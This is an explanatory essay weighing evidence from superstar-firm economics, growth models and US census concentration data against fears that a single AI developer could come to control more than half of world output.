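# Does the evidence on superstar firms support fears of an economic takeover by one AI developer?

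## What an economic takeover by one AI developer would mean

In an economic takeover, one company would produce or control more than half of the world's economic output. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) fear that an AI developer could become that company. Economists have never observed anything close to this, but they have spent decades studying the milder dominance of superstar firms. These are the few companies that hold a large share of their industry's sales, usually with high productivity and high profit margins. Google is an example in web search.

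The fear is that one developer would gain a lead in AI, then use the money it earned to buy computing power and talent that widened the lead. Eventually its AI would do so much of the world's valuable work, and the developer would own so many of the machines the AI directs, that most of the world's output would belong to the developer. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely a "decisive strategic advantage". Military superiority is the obvious way to get one. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explores an economic route. It concludes that a single company could also take this route, though this is unlikely.

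### Three levels of dominance

Warnings about the power of AI companies often run together three outcomes that differ enormously in size.

The weakest form of takeover is a frontier AI monopoly, in which one company alone has the most capable AI and no rival comes close. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), a law-review article, describes a similar concern among legal scholars, think tanks and economists that a handful of companies will monopolise the market for AI or divide it among themselves. They think AI may well be a natural monopoly, which is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more firms could. The article argues that it is not.

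One developer could have a monopoly on the most advanced AI models and still face competition from less advanced ones. Korinek and Vipra (2024) expect competition among models behind the frontier to be quite intense. Customers who can manage with the second-best model may have several sellers to choose from, which limits what the leader can charge. How much a frontier monopoly is worth depends on how much better the leading model is and how many tasks require the extra capability.

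Windfall profits are a company's yearly profits above 1% of gross world product, the sum of all countries' GDP. The threshold comes from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), which proposes that AI developers promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large future profits. *The Windfall Clause* offers 1% as an indicative figure and counts profits before income tax.

The threshold of one per cent of gross world product is about $1.28 trillion of profit in 2026. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses the International Monetary Fund's October 2026 forecasts, puts gross world product for that year at more than $128 trillion. For 2025, the last full year, FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* gives the World Bank's figure of $118.35 trillion, which makes the threshold about $1.18 trillion. Both totals convert national currencies at market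 exchange rates, which suits a comparison with company accounts. Economists often compare countries at purchasing power parity instead, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. On that basis, the world economy is about $223 trillion in 2026, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), and the threshold would be about $2.2 trillion.

The Windfall Clause measures profits against the size of the world economy. In the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), a podcast interview, O'Keefe conceded that this measure is "slightly weird", but argued that the relative size of the profits is what matters. A profit that looks enormous now might look modest in a much larger economy, and the proposal is partly meant for cases of very fast growth. The dollar threshold therefore changes with the size of the world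 economy. It was about $860 billion in 2020, and on the IMF's April 2026 projections it will reach about $1.58 trillion in 2031.

The 1% threshold is where payments become heavy in an illustrative schedule by O'Keefe and colleagues, and it has no special significance in economics. The schedule works like income tax brackets. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%. A company with profits of 2% of gross world product, or about $2.6 trillion today, would pay about a tenth of them, some $270 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues knew of no company in history that had reached the 1% threshold.

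An economic takeover would be far larger still, since half of gross world product is about $64 trillion a year. By Voronoi's figures, the United States produces $32.6 trillion and China $21.6 trillion, so one company would have to produce about $10 trillion more than both countries combined.

Output here means value added, which is a company's sales minus what it buys from other companies. GDP is a sum of value added, because adding up sales would count the steel in a car twice, once when the steelmaker sells it and again when the carmaker does. Comparing a company's revenue with a country's GDP therefore makes the company look too big. Most of a company's value added goes to its workers or its owners, and economists call the workers' part the labour share. A developer whose AI did nearly all the work would have a tiny labour share, and its profits could come close to its whole value added.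 If such a developer had just crossed the windfall threshold, it would still need to grow almost fifty times larger, relative to the world economy, to reach a takeover.

The definition of a takeover includes controlling output as well as producing it because GDP statistics count output in the country where it is produced, whoever owns the factory. Forethought raises the possibility that AI companies could capture most of the gains from production in other countries, or gradually buy up the physical capital there. Such a company might control a lot of output that the statistics assign to Germany or Brazil.

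| Level of dominance | What one company has | Size in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI monopoly | The most capable AI, with no close rival | No fixed sum |
| Windfall profits | Yearly profits above 1% of gross world product | About $1.28 trillion of profit |
| Economic takeover | More than half of world output | About $64 trillion of value added |

A company can reach one level without reaching the next. It might hold a frontier monopoly for six months and earn little from it, because customers make do with cheaper models or a rival catches up before the leader has built enough data centres to meet demand. Windfall profits do not require a monopoly, since two or three companies could earn them at the same time. But a company with half of world output would almost certainly have windfall profits, unless it sold at cost or spent nearly all its income on research.

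### One company or a small group

Much of the writing on AI and economic power concerns a few dominant companies, but it can easily be mistaken for support for fears about one. O'Keefe and colleagues thought that AI could have features of a "natural global oligopoly", an industry that tends to end up with one or a few dominant firms. Serving one more customer costs a digital company little, and many digital products become more useful as more people use them. AI may also give companies that work in many fields an advantage over specialists, if what a system learns in one field helps it in another. But O'Keefe and colleagues also recognized that if AI skills prove hard to transfer between fields, the result might be many monopolies, each confined to its own industry.

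One scenario for the small-group outcome has four to six technology giants dominating frontier AI over the next decade. Powerful AI nevertheless becomes almost free, and everyone has it. Other companies make their living by applying AI to particular sectors, such as transport or health care, and there the advantages of scale are so great that independent users cannot compete. Some 10 to 20 superstar firms, AI developers among them, end up driving most new economic growth in each major region of the world, with perhaps one to three firms in each sector. *Forging a New AGI Social Contract* has a similar picture, in which superstar firms with a tenth of the human workers capture a sizable portion of growth. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work.)

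That would be a very unequal world, but it falls well short of an economic takeover. Suppose there are five major regions with 20 such firms each, and these 100 firms together produce half of world output. The average firm then produces 0.5% of world output. With ten firms in each of three regions, the average is about 1.7%, still far below half. Firms that captured most new growth would also not immediately produce most output. If the world economy grows by 3% a year, roughly its present pace, a group of firms that captured all growth from now on would need about 23 years to reach half of total output. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, they would need less than three.

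The number of AI companies also affects who keeps the gains. Forethought gives the example of American AI systems that instruct workers in German factories. A single AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the benefit. If several AI companies competed, the German firms that supply the factories might keep most of it instead.

### How economists measure dominance

The simplest measure is the concentration ratio, the share of an industry's sales made by its largest firms. CR4 is the share of the top four firms, and CR20 is the share of the top twenty. The ratio doesn't show how the top firms divide those sales among themselves. In an industry with only four firms, CR4 is 100% whether each firm has 25% of sales or one has 70% and the others have 10% each.

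The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) can tell these two industries apart. To compute it, one squares each firm's percentage share and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

This gives 4 × 25² = 2,500 for the four equal firms and 70² + 3 × 10² = 5,200 for the industry with a leader. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US antitrust agencies called a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

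Both measures depend on how the statistician defines the industry. A company might have most of the sales of AI chatbots but only a small share of the sales of software. Both measures also describe one industry at a time, which limits what they can show about a takeover. If an industry makes up 2% of world output, a company with 60% of that industry has roughly 1.2% of world output. It would need the same position in more than forty industries of that size to reach half. Even a real rise in concentration within industries is therefore weak evidence of a takeover, unless the same company comes to lead one industry after another.

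A markup is the price of a product divided by the cost of producing one more unit. If one more unit costs $10 to make and sells for $15, the markup is 1.5. High markups suggest that a firm can raise its prices without losing many customers, but they don't prove that its profits are high. An AI developer might charge five times what it costs to answer one more query and still lose money, because the markup doesn't include the billions it spent on training the model.

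Intangible capital is the stock of lasting assets that have no physical form, such as software, data, designs, brands and ways of organising work. A trained AI model is a fairly pure example, because it is a very large file of numbers, though it needs physical chips to run.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology or method from the firms that first have it to others. Rivals hire a leader's engineers, read its publications, take its products apart, or learn from its success that something is possible. Copying is usually easier than discovering, so followers can grow faster than leaders. In AI, diffusion can mean that more customers rent a developer's system, which makes the developer richer, or that rivals learn to build an equally good one, which shrinks the developer's lead.

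### Why superstar firms are the comparison

No company has ever carried out an economic takeover, so the closest evidence comes from superstar firms, which economists have measured over many years and in many countries. Like AI developers, these firms spend heavily before the first sale, serve each further customer at low cost, and hold a large stock of intangible capital. O'Keefe and colleagues, writing about AI, feared that most of its benefits could go to the shareholders of "superstar" technology firms. Any developer would also have to become an unusually large superstar firm before it could account for half of world output, so evidence about what stops such firms from growing bears directly on whether it could grow beyond that stage.

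The comparison with past superstar firms is weakest for the most feared case, in which a developer's AI does its research and management. Past superstar firms relied on human employees for that work. A developer that didn't might grow in ways that no earlier company could, so a limit that held for retailers and software companies need not hold for it.

For every kind of evidence, we need to consider how large leads get and how long they last. A report from RAND, an American research institute, describes two views on how long a lead in AGI would last. On the first view, AGI will transform the economy, but rivals will invest and imitate, so early advantages will erode and only the speed is uncertain. On the second, AGI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that let a leader stay ahead permanently.

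How long a developer must stay ahead depends on how fast it grows, so the two questions have to be answered together. Suppose a developer produces 1% of world output. To reach half, it must become as large as the rest of the world economy, which means its output relative to the rest must double between six and seven times. The developer would have to stay ahead for almost seven years if each doubling takes a year, but only about seven months if each takes a month.

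## Growth models in which one company outgrows the world economy

In a Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, Tom Davidson describes how a leader in AI might repeatedly double in size while everyone else falls behind. He calls the whole essay speculative. Most of his argument concerns a country, and he discusses a single company only in an appendix. The company case builds on the country case, but some of his replies to objections work only for a country.

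### Why accelerating growth widens a lead

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, one that is eight times as large as the other today will still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson expects this to change if AGI can do physical as well as intellectual work. A country could then spend part of its output on chips and robots, which would act as extra workers, and their output would pay for still more chips and robots. The growth rate would rise as the economy grew. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

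He illustrates the idea with an equation for hyperbolic growth:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is initial output, t is the number of years since the start, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose two economies start with outputs of 100 and 50, and k is 0.0003 for both. The larger one grows at 3% a year at first, and the smaller one at 1.5%.

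| Years from the start | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 20 | 250 | 71 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 91 | 11 |
| 33 | 10,000 | 99 | 101 |

After 33 years the larger economy produces 99% of their combined output. A few months later its output in the equation becomes infinite, which is impossible, so the equation can hold only until growth runs into physical limits. The argument works only if the lead becomes overwhelming before then.

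Davidson imagines two countries on the same accelerating growth path, with the leader's economy 50% larger. At today's growth rate of 3%, the leader is about 14 years ahead. It stays 14 years ahead, but the gap in output widens as growth accelerates. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large. Davidson thinks that with the best possible technology, output could eventually double in weeks.

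The same equation that might let a large country outgrow the rest of the world would leave a company behind, because a company is too small. A company with 1% of world output faces an economy 99 times its size. If k is the same for both, the rest of the world grows 99 times as fast, and the company's share of world output becomes negligible. The company could grow faster than everyone else only if its own k were more than 99 times as large, which would take far better technology that nobody else could use.

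### Trade, suppliers and copying

Even a large country can be too small to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the other countries could still trade with one another, and together they would outgrow it. Davidson accepts this objection and concludes that a country, or a bloc of allies, needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

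He thinks that the leading AI country might reach that point, and he points to Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. The United States now produces one dollar for every three produced elsewhere. If that ratio rose eightfold, it would produce eight dollars for every three, or just over 70% of the total. Britain's example is weak support because its rise took four centuries and ended at 8% of world output, and a small share is much easier to multiply by eight than a large one.

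Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. For example, the machines that print the most advanced chips come only from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson replies that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, but a country that had produced more than half of world output would still do so. If its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. He thinks the country would more likely end trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get better terms.

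A company that produces 1% or 2% of world output cannot make that threat. It needs ASML, chip factories, power companies and mines more than they need it. Those suppliers could demand a large share of the gains, or wait a few months for a second developer to catch up and then sell to both.

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. During the twentieth century, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States by adopting existing technologies. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 AI model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made such systems easier to reproduce, because it included a graph of how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer. Customers can also train another model on the outputs of one they rent, or take apart a robot they buy to learn how it works.

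The leading country could try to prevent copying, but its government would have to forbid its own companies from making profitable sales abroad. AI is also most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen abroad, even if American AI directs it. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to prevent copying. He is less certain about this than about any other part of his argument.

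A company's management can refuse any sale that would help a rival, whereas a country's firms compete with each other to make such sales. Davidson thinks copying would therefore be less of a problem for a company than for a country. But every refused sale costs the company revenue, and it would need enormous revenue to expand.

Davidson also considers whether a lead could become permanent. Only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever first learned to collect the rest could gain far more resources than today's economy has. If a country with 60% of world output could claim only 60% of those resources, it would keep its dominance but not increase it. He leaves open whether the first to arrive could take much more.

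### How a company might do it

The first of the two steps the company must take is to gain a monopoly on frontier AI. Davidson suggests that it might be the first to automate AI research, which would give it a burst of progress, and then secure its lead by buying most of the world's AI computing power. It could also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals. If it succeeded, it would control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality.

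Thinking alone would not be enough to produce half of world output, because building houses and growing food also take physical capital. So the company must also acquire more than half of the world's factories, machines, buildings and other physical capital. Davidson puts the existing stock at about $400 trillion, four times the world's annual output of roughly $100 trillion. Buying this stock is not feasible. At $1 trillion a year, more than the US government spends on physical capital, it would take 400 years.

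The company would instead have to build its own capital, using robots and factories that make more robots and factories, before rivals ended its monopoly. Davidson makes what he calls a generous assumption, that the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before a rival catches up. If its capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion by the end of that period.

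A company with windfall profits could accumulate the first $1 trillion, but would struggle to double it quickly enough. Davidson himself estimates that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI. That would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, but a company that started with $1 trillion would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months.

| Doubling time | Capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
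|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | Just under 9 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | About 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | About 26 months |
| 6 months | $2.8 trillion | About 4.3 years |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | About 8.6 years |

These figures assume that the rest of the world's capital does not grow. If it grew by 3% a year, a company whose capital doubled yearly would need about nine years to overtake it. If the rest of the world had the same robots, its capital would double just as quickly and the company would never overtake it. The world's capital is also larger now. At four times the 2026 estimate of gross world product, it is about $512 trillion, so even nine monthly doublings would leave the company roughly level with everyone else.

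Other changes to the assumptions help the company less than one might expect. Starting with $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion saves it between three and four doublings. If its superior AI let it produce half of world output with only a quarter of the world's capital, it would save fewer than two. Accelerating growth would help more. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, the company could complete nine doublings in nine months with an initial doubling time of about 1.7 months. But that initial pace is still about seven times as fast as Davidson's estimate.

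Davidson considers the route plausible but unlikely, because the company would need a strong monopoly, machines that copy themselves very quickly, and a government that did not intervene. Any government would have strong reasons to intervene, because the company could turn its industrial capacity into military power.

Davidson later added a note that makes the route look more plausible. He had estimated how fast capital would double just after AGI arrives. He now thinks the estimate should apply to a later point, after a "software intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves its own software. The company would then have much better AI to design its robots, so their numbers might double faster. He does not give a new doubling time in the note.

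### Whether a few months would be enough

Readers who replied to the essay online argued that Davidson had overstated the importance of copying. People take months or years to buy a new product, dissect it and learn to make something similar. If AI sped up the leader's progress a hundredfold, a six-month lag would equal 50 years of progress at the ordinary pace. A robot would be obsolete by the time a rival had copied it. Spying would also become harder, because AI systems would hold the secrets that human employees hold now.

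Davidson replies that AI would speed up copying too, so copying should remain easier than inventing, provided both sides have good AI. The dispute is therefore mainly about how good the follower's AI would be. If rivals can build or rent something close to the leader's model, they can copy at nearly the leader's speed. But if the leader keeps its best model to itself, and its progress is a hundred times faster, a six-month lead might be decisive.

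The leader in that case is still limited by how fast physical capital can grow. A six-month lead in software doesn't create factories, and if factories double once a year, six months allows only half a doubling. The readers' argument therefore holds only if the fast software progress carries over into mines, power plants and construction. Economists have measured lags in copying, at least for human engineers, but nobody has observed a factory system that doubles in a month.

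### Why firms stop growing

In Davidson's calculation, $512 trillion of capital is as easy to manage as $1 trillion. Real firms tend to become harder to run as they grow, and economists have long used this to explain why one giant firm does not do everything. AI might make large firms easier to run.

One reason for the limit is that useful knowledge is scattered. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners could never run an economy well because they could not gather what people know about their own time and place, such as which customers are loyal or which lorries are half empty. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI makes such knowledge much easier to move. It can read old records, learn a skilled worker's methods from recordings, and find patterns that no person has noticed. It can also process far more information at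 once than a human manager.

They apply this in a model of a firm with a headquarters and local managers, such as a chain of cafés. If only the local manager knows what the neighbourhood likes to eat, headquarters gains little by owning the ovens. The manager should own them, because a manager who could leave and keep a working café has more reason to learn the business well. Once AI can transfer the manager's knowledge, headquarters can own both the knowledge and the ovens and coordinate all the cafés.

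Central ownership has a cost, since managers who own nothing make less effort. For two managers, it is certain to be better in the model if

λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs all the assets together, and α is the share of the value of that effort that a manager could achieve alone. If α is 0.2, coordination has to make effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. Central ownership may still win below that level, but the model does not guarantee it.

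The number of cafés that headquarters can keep track of also matters. Suppose there are 100 cafés, α is again 0.2, and headquarters can keep track of only 50. Central ownership is then sure to win only if coordination makes effort more than about 2.4 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.2.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why control might remain local anyway. Some knowledge is hard to write down, such as how to read a face or handle a delicate object. AI systems also struggle with rare cases, where they have little data. Signals take time to travel, so a trading system or a rover on Mars has to make some decisions on the spot. Competition law, privacy rules and professional licensing can block central control, and people may want a human judge or pilot. AI could also strengthen local control by giving a café owner knowledge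 that only headquarters used to have.

They expect most of these forces to weaken as AI improves. In slides under the same title, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) accept that the laws of physics require some decentralisation, but say the economy could still be "vastly more centralized than today". They treat legal limits as a matter for politics more than economics, which is reasonable for a model of efficiency, but those limits could decide whether a takeover happens.

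Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's early evidence comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest US retailers made less than 15% of the sector's sales in the 1970s and make more than 40% today. They also cite research in which firms that invested heavily in information technology grew larger, more in sales than in number of employees. The evidence on AI itself is thin. When the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small online shop, the shop failed to make a profit.

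These examples fit the theory, but they involve retailers that bought technology and used it to grow. Walmart did not make its own satellites, and the firms that sold it computers did not take over retailing. If AI favours central control, the winners might be large firms in every industry that rent AI from competing developers. A single developer would win only if it ran those businesses itself or charged so much for its AI that it took most of their gains.

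### When one machine-run firm takes the whole market

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), all at Google DeepMind, ask whether a firm would still stop growing if AI agents rather than people staffed it. They distinguish how well agents do their tasks (competence) from how well they work together (coordination). Competence raises output per worker in firms of any size, while coordination determines how output per worker changes as a firm grows.

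Their illustrative example shows why the difference matters. Adding workers to a small firm helps at first, because they can divide the work more finely. After a while those gains level off, and the trouble of working with more colleagues outweighs them. Output per worker is highest when the firm's size is

1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c is the average coordination score of its workers. Human coders with a score of 0.75 work best in firms of six. Twelve of them produce 59.5 units in two firms of six, but only 57.2 in one firm of twelve. Making every coder ten times as competent would raise output tenfold and leave the best size at six.

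Better coordination has a much larger effect. A score of 0.95 gives a best firm size of 34, and a score of 0.99 gives 174. At a score of 1 or above there is no best size, because each extra worker makes the others more productive and a larger firm always does better than a smaller one. People cannot reach a score of 1 because their attention is limited, they lose details when they hand work over, and they have their own careers to look after. Copies of one AI model might reach it, because they can share all their information and pursue the same goal.

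In the general version of the model, the outcome depends on returns to scale, meaning how much a large AI-only firm's output grows when it doubles its number of agents. If output less than doubles, firm size stays bounded, so a growing market fills up with more firms and each one's market share shrinks towards zero. If output more than doubles, the largest firm has the lowest costs, and in a very large market nearly all production ends up in firms about as large as the market itself.

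A large firm's output is roughly proportional to its size raised to a power γ, so output grows faster than size when γ is above 1. With γ at 1.1, a firm could produce a thousand times as much for about 530 times the cost, and splitting it up would be wasteful. A small improvement in coordination that raised γ from just below 1 to just above it could therefore reorganise an industry, even if the change did not show up in ordinary tests of AI ability.

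Current AI is well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite estimates of γ between 0.48 and 0.68 for teams of AI agents, so doubling the number of agents raises output by only 40% to 60%. They caution that these estimates probably understate the value of teams because they ignore how much sooner a team finishes. They also cite studies in which such teams failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, often because agents misunderstood one another or lost information when handing over work.

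Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite some of the same research in their case for central control, since one strong AI agent often did better than a team. The two readings are compatible, because a single agent may be best at making a firm's decisions, but a company that produced half of world output would need huge numbers of agents working at once, which current systems do badly.

Even above the threshold, the model falls short of an economic takeover in three ways. It describes the market for one product, and a firm that won that market would not automatically win others. Demand also limits the firm. As coordination improves further, the firm needs fewer agents to meet demand, so its workforce eventually shrinks even while output rises. Most importantly, the giant firm only breaks even, because any firm in the model can rent the same AI at the same price, and a winner that charged more than its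 costs would lose its place to a newcomer.

A developer with a frontier AI monopoly could escape that last limit by refusing to rent out its best model, or by raising the rent. The growth model takes the price of AI as given, so it cannot show how much such a developer would earn. Imas and colleagues stress that their results are not forecasts. They expect regulation, competition between AI providers, capacity shortages and rigid supply contracts to prevent a runaway firm in practice.

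### Absorbing the economy instead of outgrowing it

In Davidson's scenario, the company builds a new economy beside the old one. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how AI companies might instead absorb the existing economy. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that would be very bad.

In this scenario, governments want growth and fear losing to foreign rivals, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. They also provide money and security, and may restrict competition so that the strongest companies can move faster. The AI sector gradually merges with the state's military and intelligence agencies to form what Carvalho calls the "AI complex".

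A complex of government-backed AI companies could become an "AI black hole" that absorbs much of the global economy. Government backing lets these companies borrow more cheaply than other firms and so outbid them for land, power plants, chip makers and businesses that use AI. Many firms would want to join the complex because its rules are lighter.

AI companies could also take other firms' profits without buying the firms, through what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a bank could save $100 million a year by replacing staff with AI. Before replacing them, it would pay at most $100 million a year for the AI. Once its experienced staff have gone, rebuilding the old operation might cost an extra $50 million a year, so the developer could raise its price to as much as $150 million a year. An equally good rival model would prevent this, unless switching were very costly or the two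 developers agreed to keep prices high.

Hold-up avoids the hardest part of Davidson's route, because a developer that can take a factory's profits does not need to build one. Hold-up doesn't require explosive growth either. Carvalho thinks GDP might even shrink in this scenario, and a company's share of world output can rise while the total falls. But he doesn't estimate how much of the economy the complex would absorb, and he describes a few leading companies in the United States and China, closely tied to their governments, rather than a single developer.

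Carvalho also considers the opposite case. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and he took its low cost as a sign that advanced AI might be cheap to develop and run. If AGI were also cheap, small organisations could run their own, and no developer could threaten to cut them off. The profits might then go to companies that build applications on top of AI, much as Google and Amazon profited more from the internet than the firms that supplied its equipment. He thinks this would make a black hole unlikely, though large application companies could still gain considerable political power.

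### Premises to check against data

Past companies cannot show whether robots will one day copy themselves in a month. They can provide evidence on many of the other premises behind these accounts, and the present AI industry can provide evidence on the rest:

- The largest firms keep gaining market share, and one firm can come to lead in many industries.
- Very high profits last long enough to pay for further expansion.
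- The most productive firms pull away from laggard firms, which fail to catch up.
- Software, data and other intangible capital go on giving a firm an advantage even when it is already very large.
- Rivals take longer to copy a leader than the leader needs to make its lead overwhelming.
- Governments and courts leave a dominant firm alone, or act too late.
- One developer can gain a frontier AI monopoly and charge high prices for its best model.
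- Automated AI research lengthens the leader's lead instead of helping its rivals just as much.
- Large teams of AI agents reach the point where doubling their number more than doubles their output.

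## How far sales have concentrated in the largest firms

Fears of a takeover rest partly on the premises that large firms keep gaining market share and that one firm can come to lead in many industries. Economists have good evidence that leading firms gained share in many American industries after 1980. They have much less evidence that any one firm spread its lead across the economy, and by one measure the leading firms came to operate in a narrower range of industries.

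### Concentration within industries

The best-known study is *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), in which Autor, Dorn and colleagues tried to explain why workers' share of output had fallen in many rich countries. They used the US Economic Census, a government survey of businesses carried out every five years, to measure concentration from 1982 to 2012. Their data covered 676 narrow industries in six sectors that together make up about 80% of American employment and GDP.

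Their explanation starts from a formula for a single firm:

labour share = α / markup

Here α is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more labour. If α is 0.6, a firm with a markup of 1.2 pays 50% of its value added to workers, and a firm with a markup of 1.5 pays 40%.

Suppose a superstar firm with the higher markup produces 20% of an industry's value added, and ordinary firms with the lower markup produce the rest. The industry's labour share is 48%. If the superstar grows to produce half, the industry's labour share falls to 45%, even though every firm still pays its workers the same share of its value added.

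Autor and colleagues found that concentration rose in all six sectors. The table gives the average shares of the top four firms (CR4) and the top twenty (CR20), and how much each typically rose in five years.

| Sector | CR4 | Rise per five years (points) | CR20 | Rise per five years (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 43.0% | 1.0 | 72.3% | 0.9 |
| Retail trade | 22.1% | 2.3 | 38.0% | 2.7 |
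| Wholesale trade | 24.6% | 0.8 | 47.9% | 1.7 |
| Services | 13.6% | 0.8 | 24.6% | 1.0 |
| Utilities and transport | 32.7% | 1.1 | 61.4% | 1.2 |
| Finance | 28.2% | 1.8 | 57.8% | 3.3 |

The figures for finance and for utilities and transport start in 1992. Autor and colleagues advise caution about finance, where output is hard to measure.

Over the thirty years, the four largest firms' share of industry sales (CR4) rose by about 14 percentage points in retailing and 6 in manufacturing. These increases were substantial but slow. At retailing's pace, that share would take about 60 years to rise from 22% to 50%.

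To find out whether concentration and the labour share were connected, they estimated this equation across industries and five-year periods:

change in labour share = β × change in concentration + period effect + error

The period effect removes the effect of anything that affected all industries at once, such as a recession. In manufacturing, β was −0.148 for CR4, so if one industry's CR4 rose by 10 points more than another's, its labour share tended to fall by about 1.5 points more. The relationship was negative in every sector, and almost twice as strong in high-tech industries as in the rest.

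In manufacturing, the labour share (pay and benefits as a share of value added) fell by 18.5 percentage points between 1982 and 2012. The average surviving firm's labour share fell by only 0.24 points, and nearly all of the overall fall came from business moving to firms that already had low labour shares. Autor and colleagues estimate that rising concentration could account for about half of the fall in payroll as a share of sales outside finance, though they call such estimates highly speculative.

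Autor and colleagues suggest that concentration rose because competition became tougher, although we can't infer the cause from the equation. When customers can easily compare prices or buy from abroad, more of them choose the most productive firm, and its weaker rivals shrink. Large firms may also gain more from information technology, because they can spread the cost of a software system over more sales.

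Weak antitrust enforcement is a rival explanation. Autor and colleagues doubt that it is the main one, because concentration also rose in Europe, where enforcement became stricter, if anything. They also found that productivity grew faster in the American industries that concentrated most, but the link is fairly weak. In manufacturing, the correlation between the rise in CR4 and growth in value added per worker was only about 0.13.

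The cause of this concentration matters for the comparison with AI. Under the superstar explanation, large firms grew by winning customers with better products, which is also how the takeover argument begins. If they grew mainly because regulators stopped blocking mergers, their history would be less useful for judging how much a company can grow from a technical lead.

### Little change since 2012

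More recent census figures suggest that the rise has slowed or stopped. *No, Monopoly Has Not Grown* (Atkinson and Lage de Sousa, 2021) found that average CR4 rose by just one percentage point between 2002 and 2017. *Still Insignificant* (2025) adds the 2022 census. Across 889 industries, average CR4 rose from 34.3% in 2017 to 34.6% in 2022, while the median fell from 32% to 30.6%. Only 42 of the industries had a CR4 of 80% or more. Both reports come from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that argues against stricter antitrust policy, but they rely on public census data.

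ITIF's findings may differ from those of Autor and colleagues partly because the two averaged across industries differently. Autor's team gave more weight to industries with larger sales, while ITIF seems to have used a simple average. If concentration rose mostly in large industries, a simple average would understate the rise.

ITIF also points out that the census leaves out imports, which compete with American products, and includes exports, which American customers never buy. It corrected for both in 297 industries, nearly all of them in manufacturing. The correction lowered average CR4 in 2022 from 42.6% to 36.6%, and turned a small rise since 2017 into a fall of two percentage points.

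One digital industry, web search portals and other information services, moved sharply the other way, with CR4 rising by more than 35 points in five years. Some of that rise may come from changes in how the Census Bureau defines industries, a problem ITIF describes in retailing. Even so, it suggests that a few firms can take over a digital industry far faster than the averages imply. ITIF expects AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to reduce the search companies' share, so the industry may also show how quickly a new technology can threaten a leader.

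### Leading firms became narrower

An economic takeover would require a company to become dominant in many more industries, not just more dominant in its own. Autor and colleagues found that leading firms had instead become more specialised.

In 1982, the largest firm in an industry also operated in 13 other industries on average, compared with fewer than nine in 2012. Firms also became less likely to lead in several industries. A firm in the top four of one industry was also in the top four of 0.37 others, on average, in 1982 and 0.24 in 2012. Autor and colleagues conclude that companies like Amazon, which have become dominant in several industries, are exceptions.

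This is some of the strongest statistical evidence that superstar firms are not already heading toward an economic takeover, because the typical leader was moving away from one.

Hoberg and Phillips (2025), in *Scope, Scale, and Concentration*, find instead that American firms have become broader. They used software that compares the meaning of texts to analyse how firms describe their businesses in annual reports. By this measure, firms' scope grew by nearly 60% over 30 years. After allowing for this growth, they find that concentration within markets has not increased.

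Autor and colleagues counted the census industries in which each industry's leading firms had shops, offices or factories. Hoberg and Phillips measured the range of products described by firms that publish annual reports, whether or not those firms led an industry. A software company that starts selling data storage might enter a new market by Hoberg and Phillips's measure while remaining in the same census industry. A large firm that sold off distant businesses and added products close to its main one could therefore appear in fewer census industries while offering a wider range of products.

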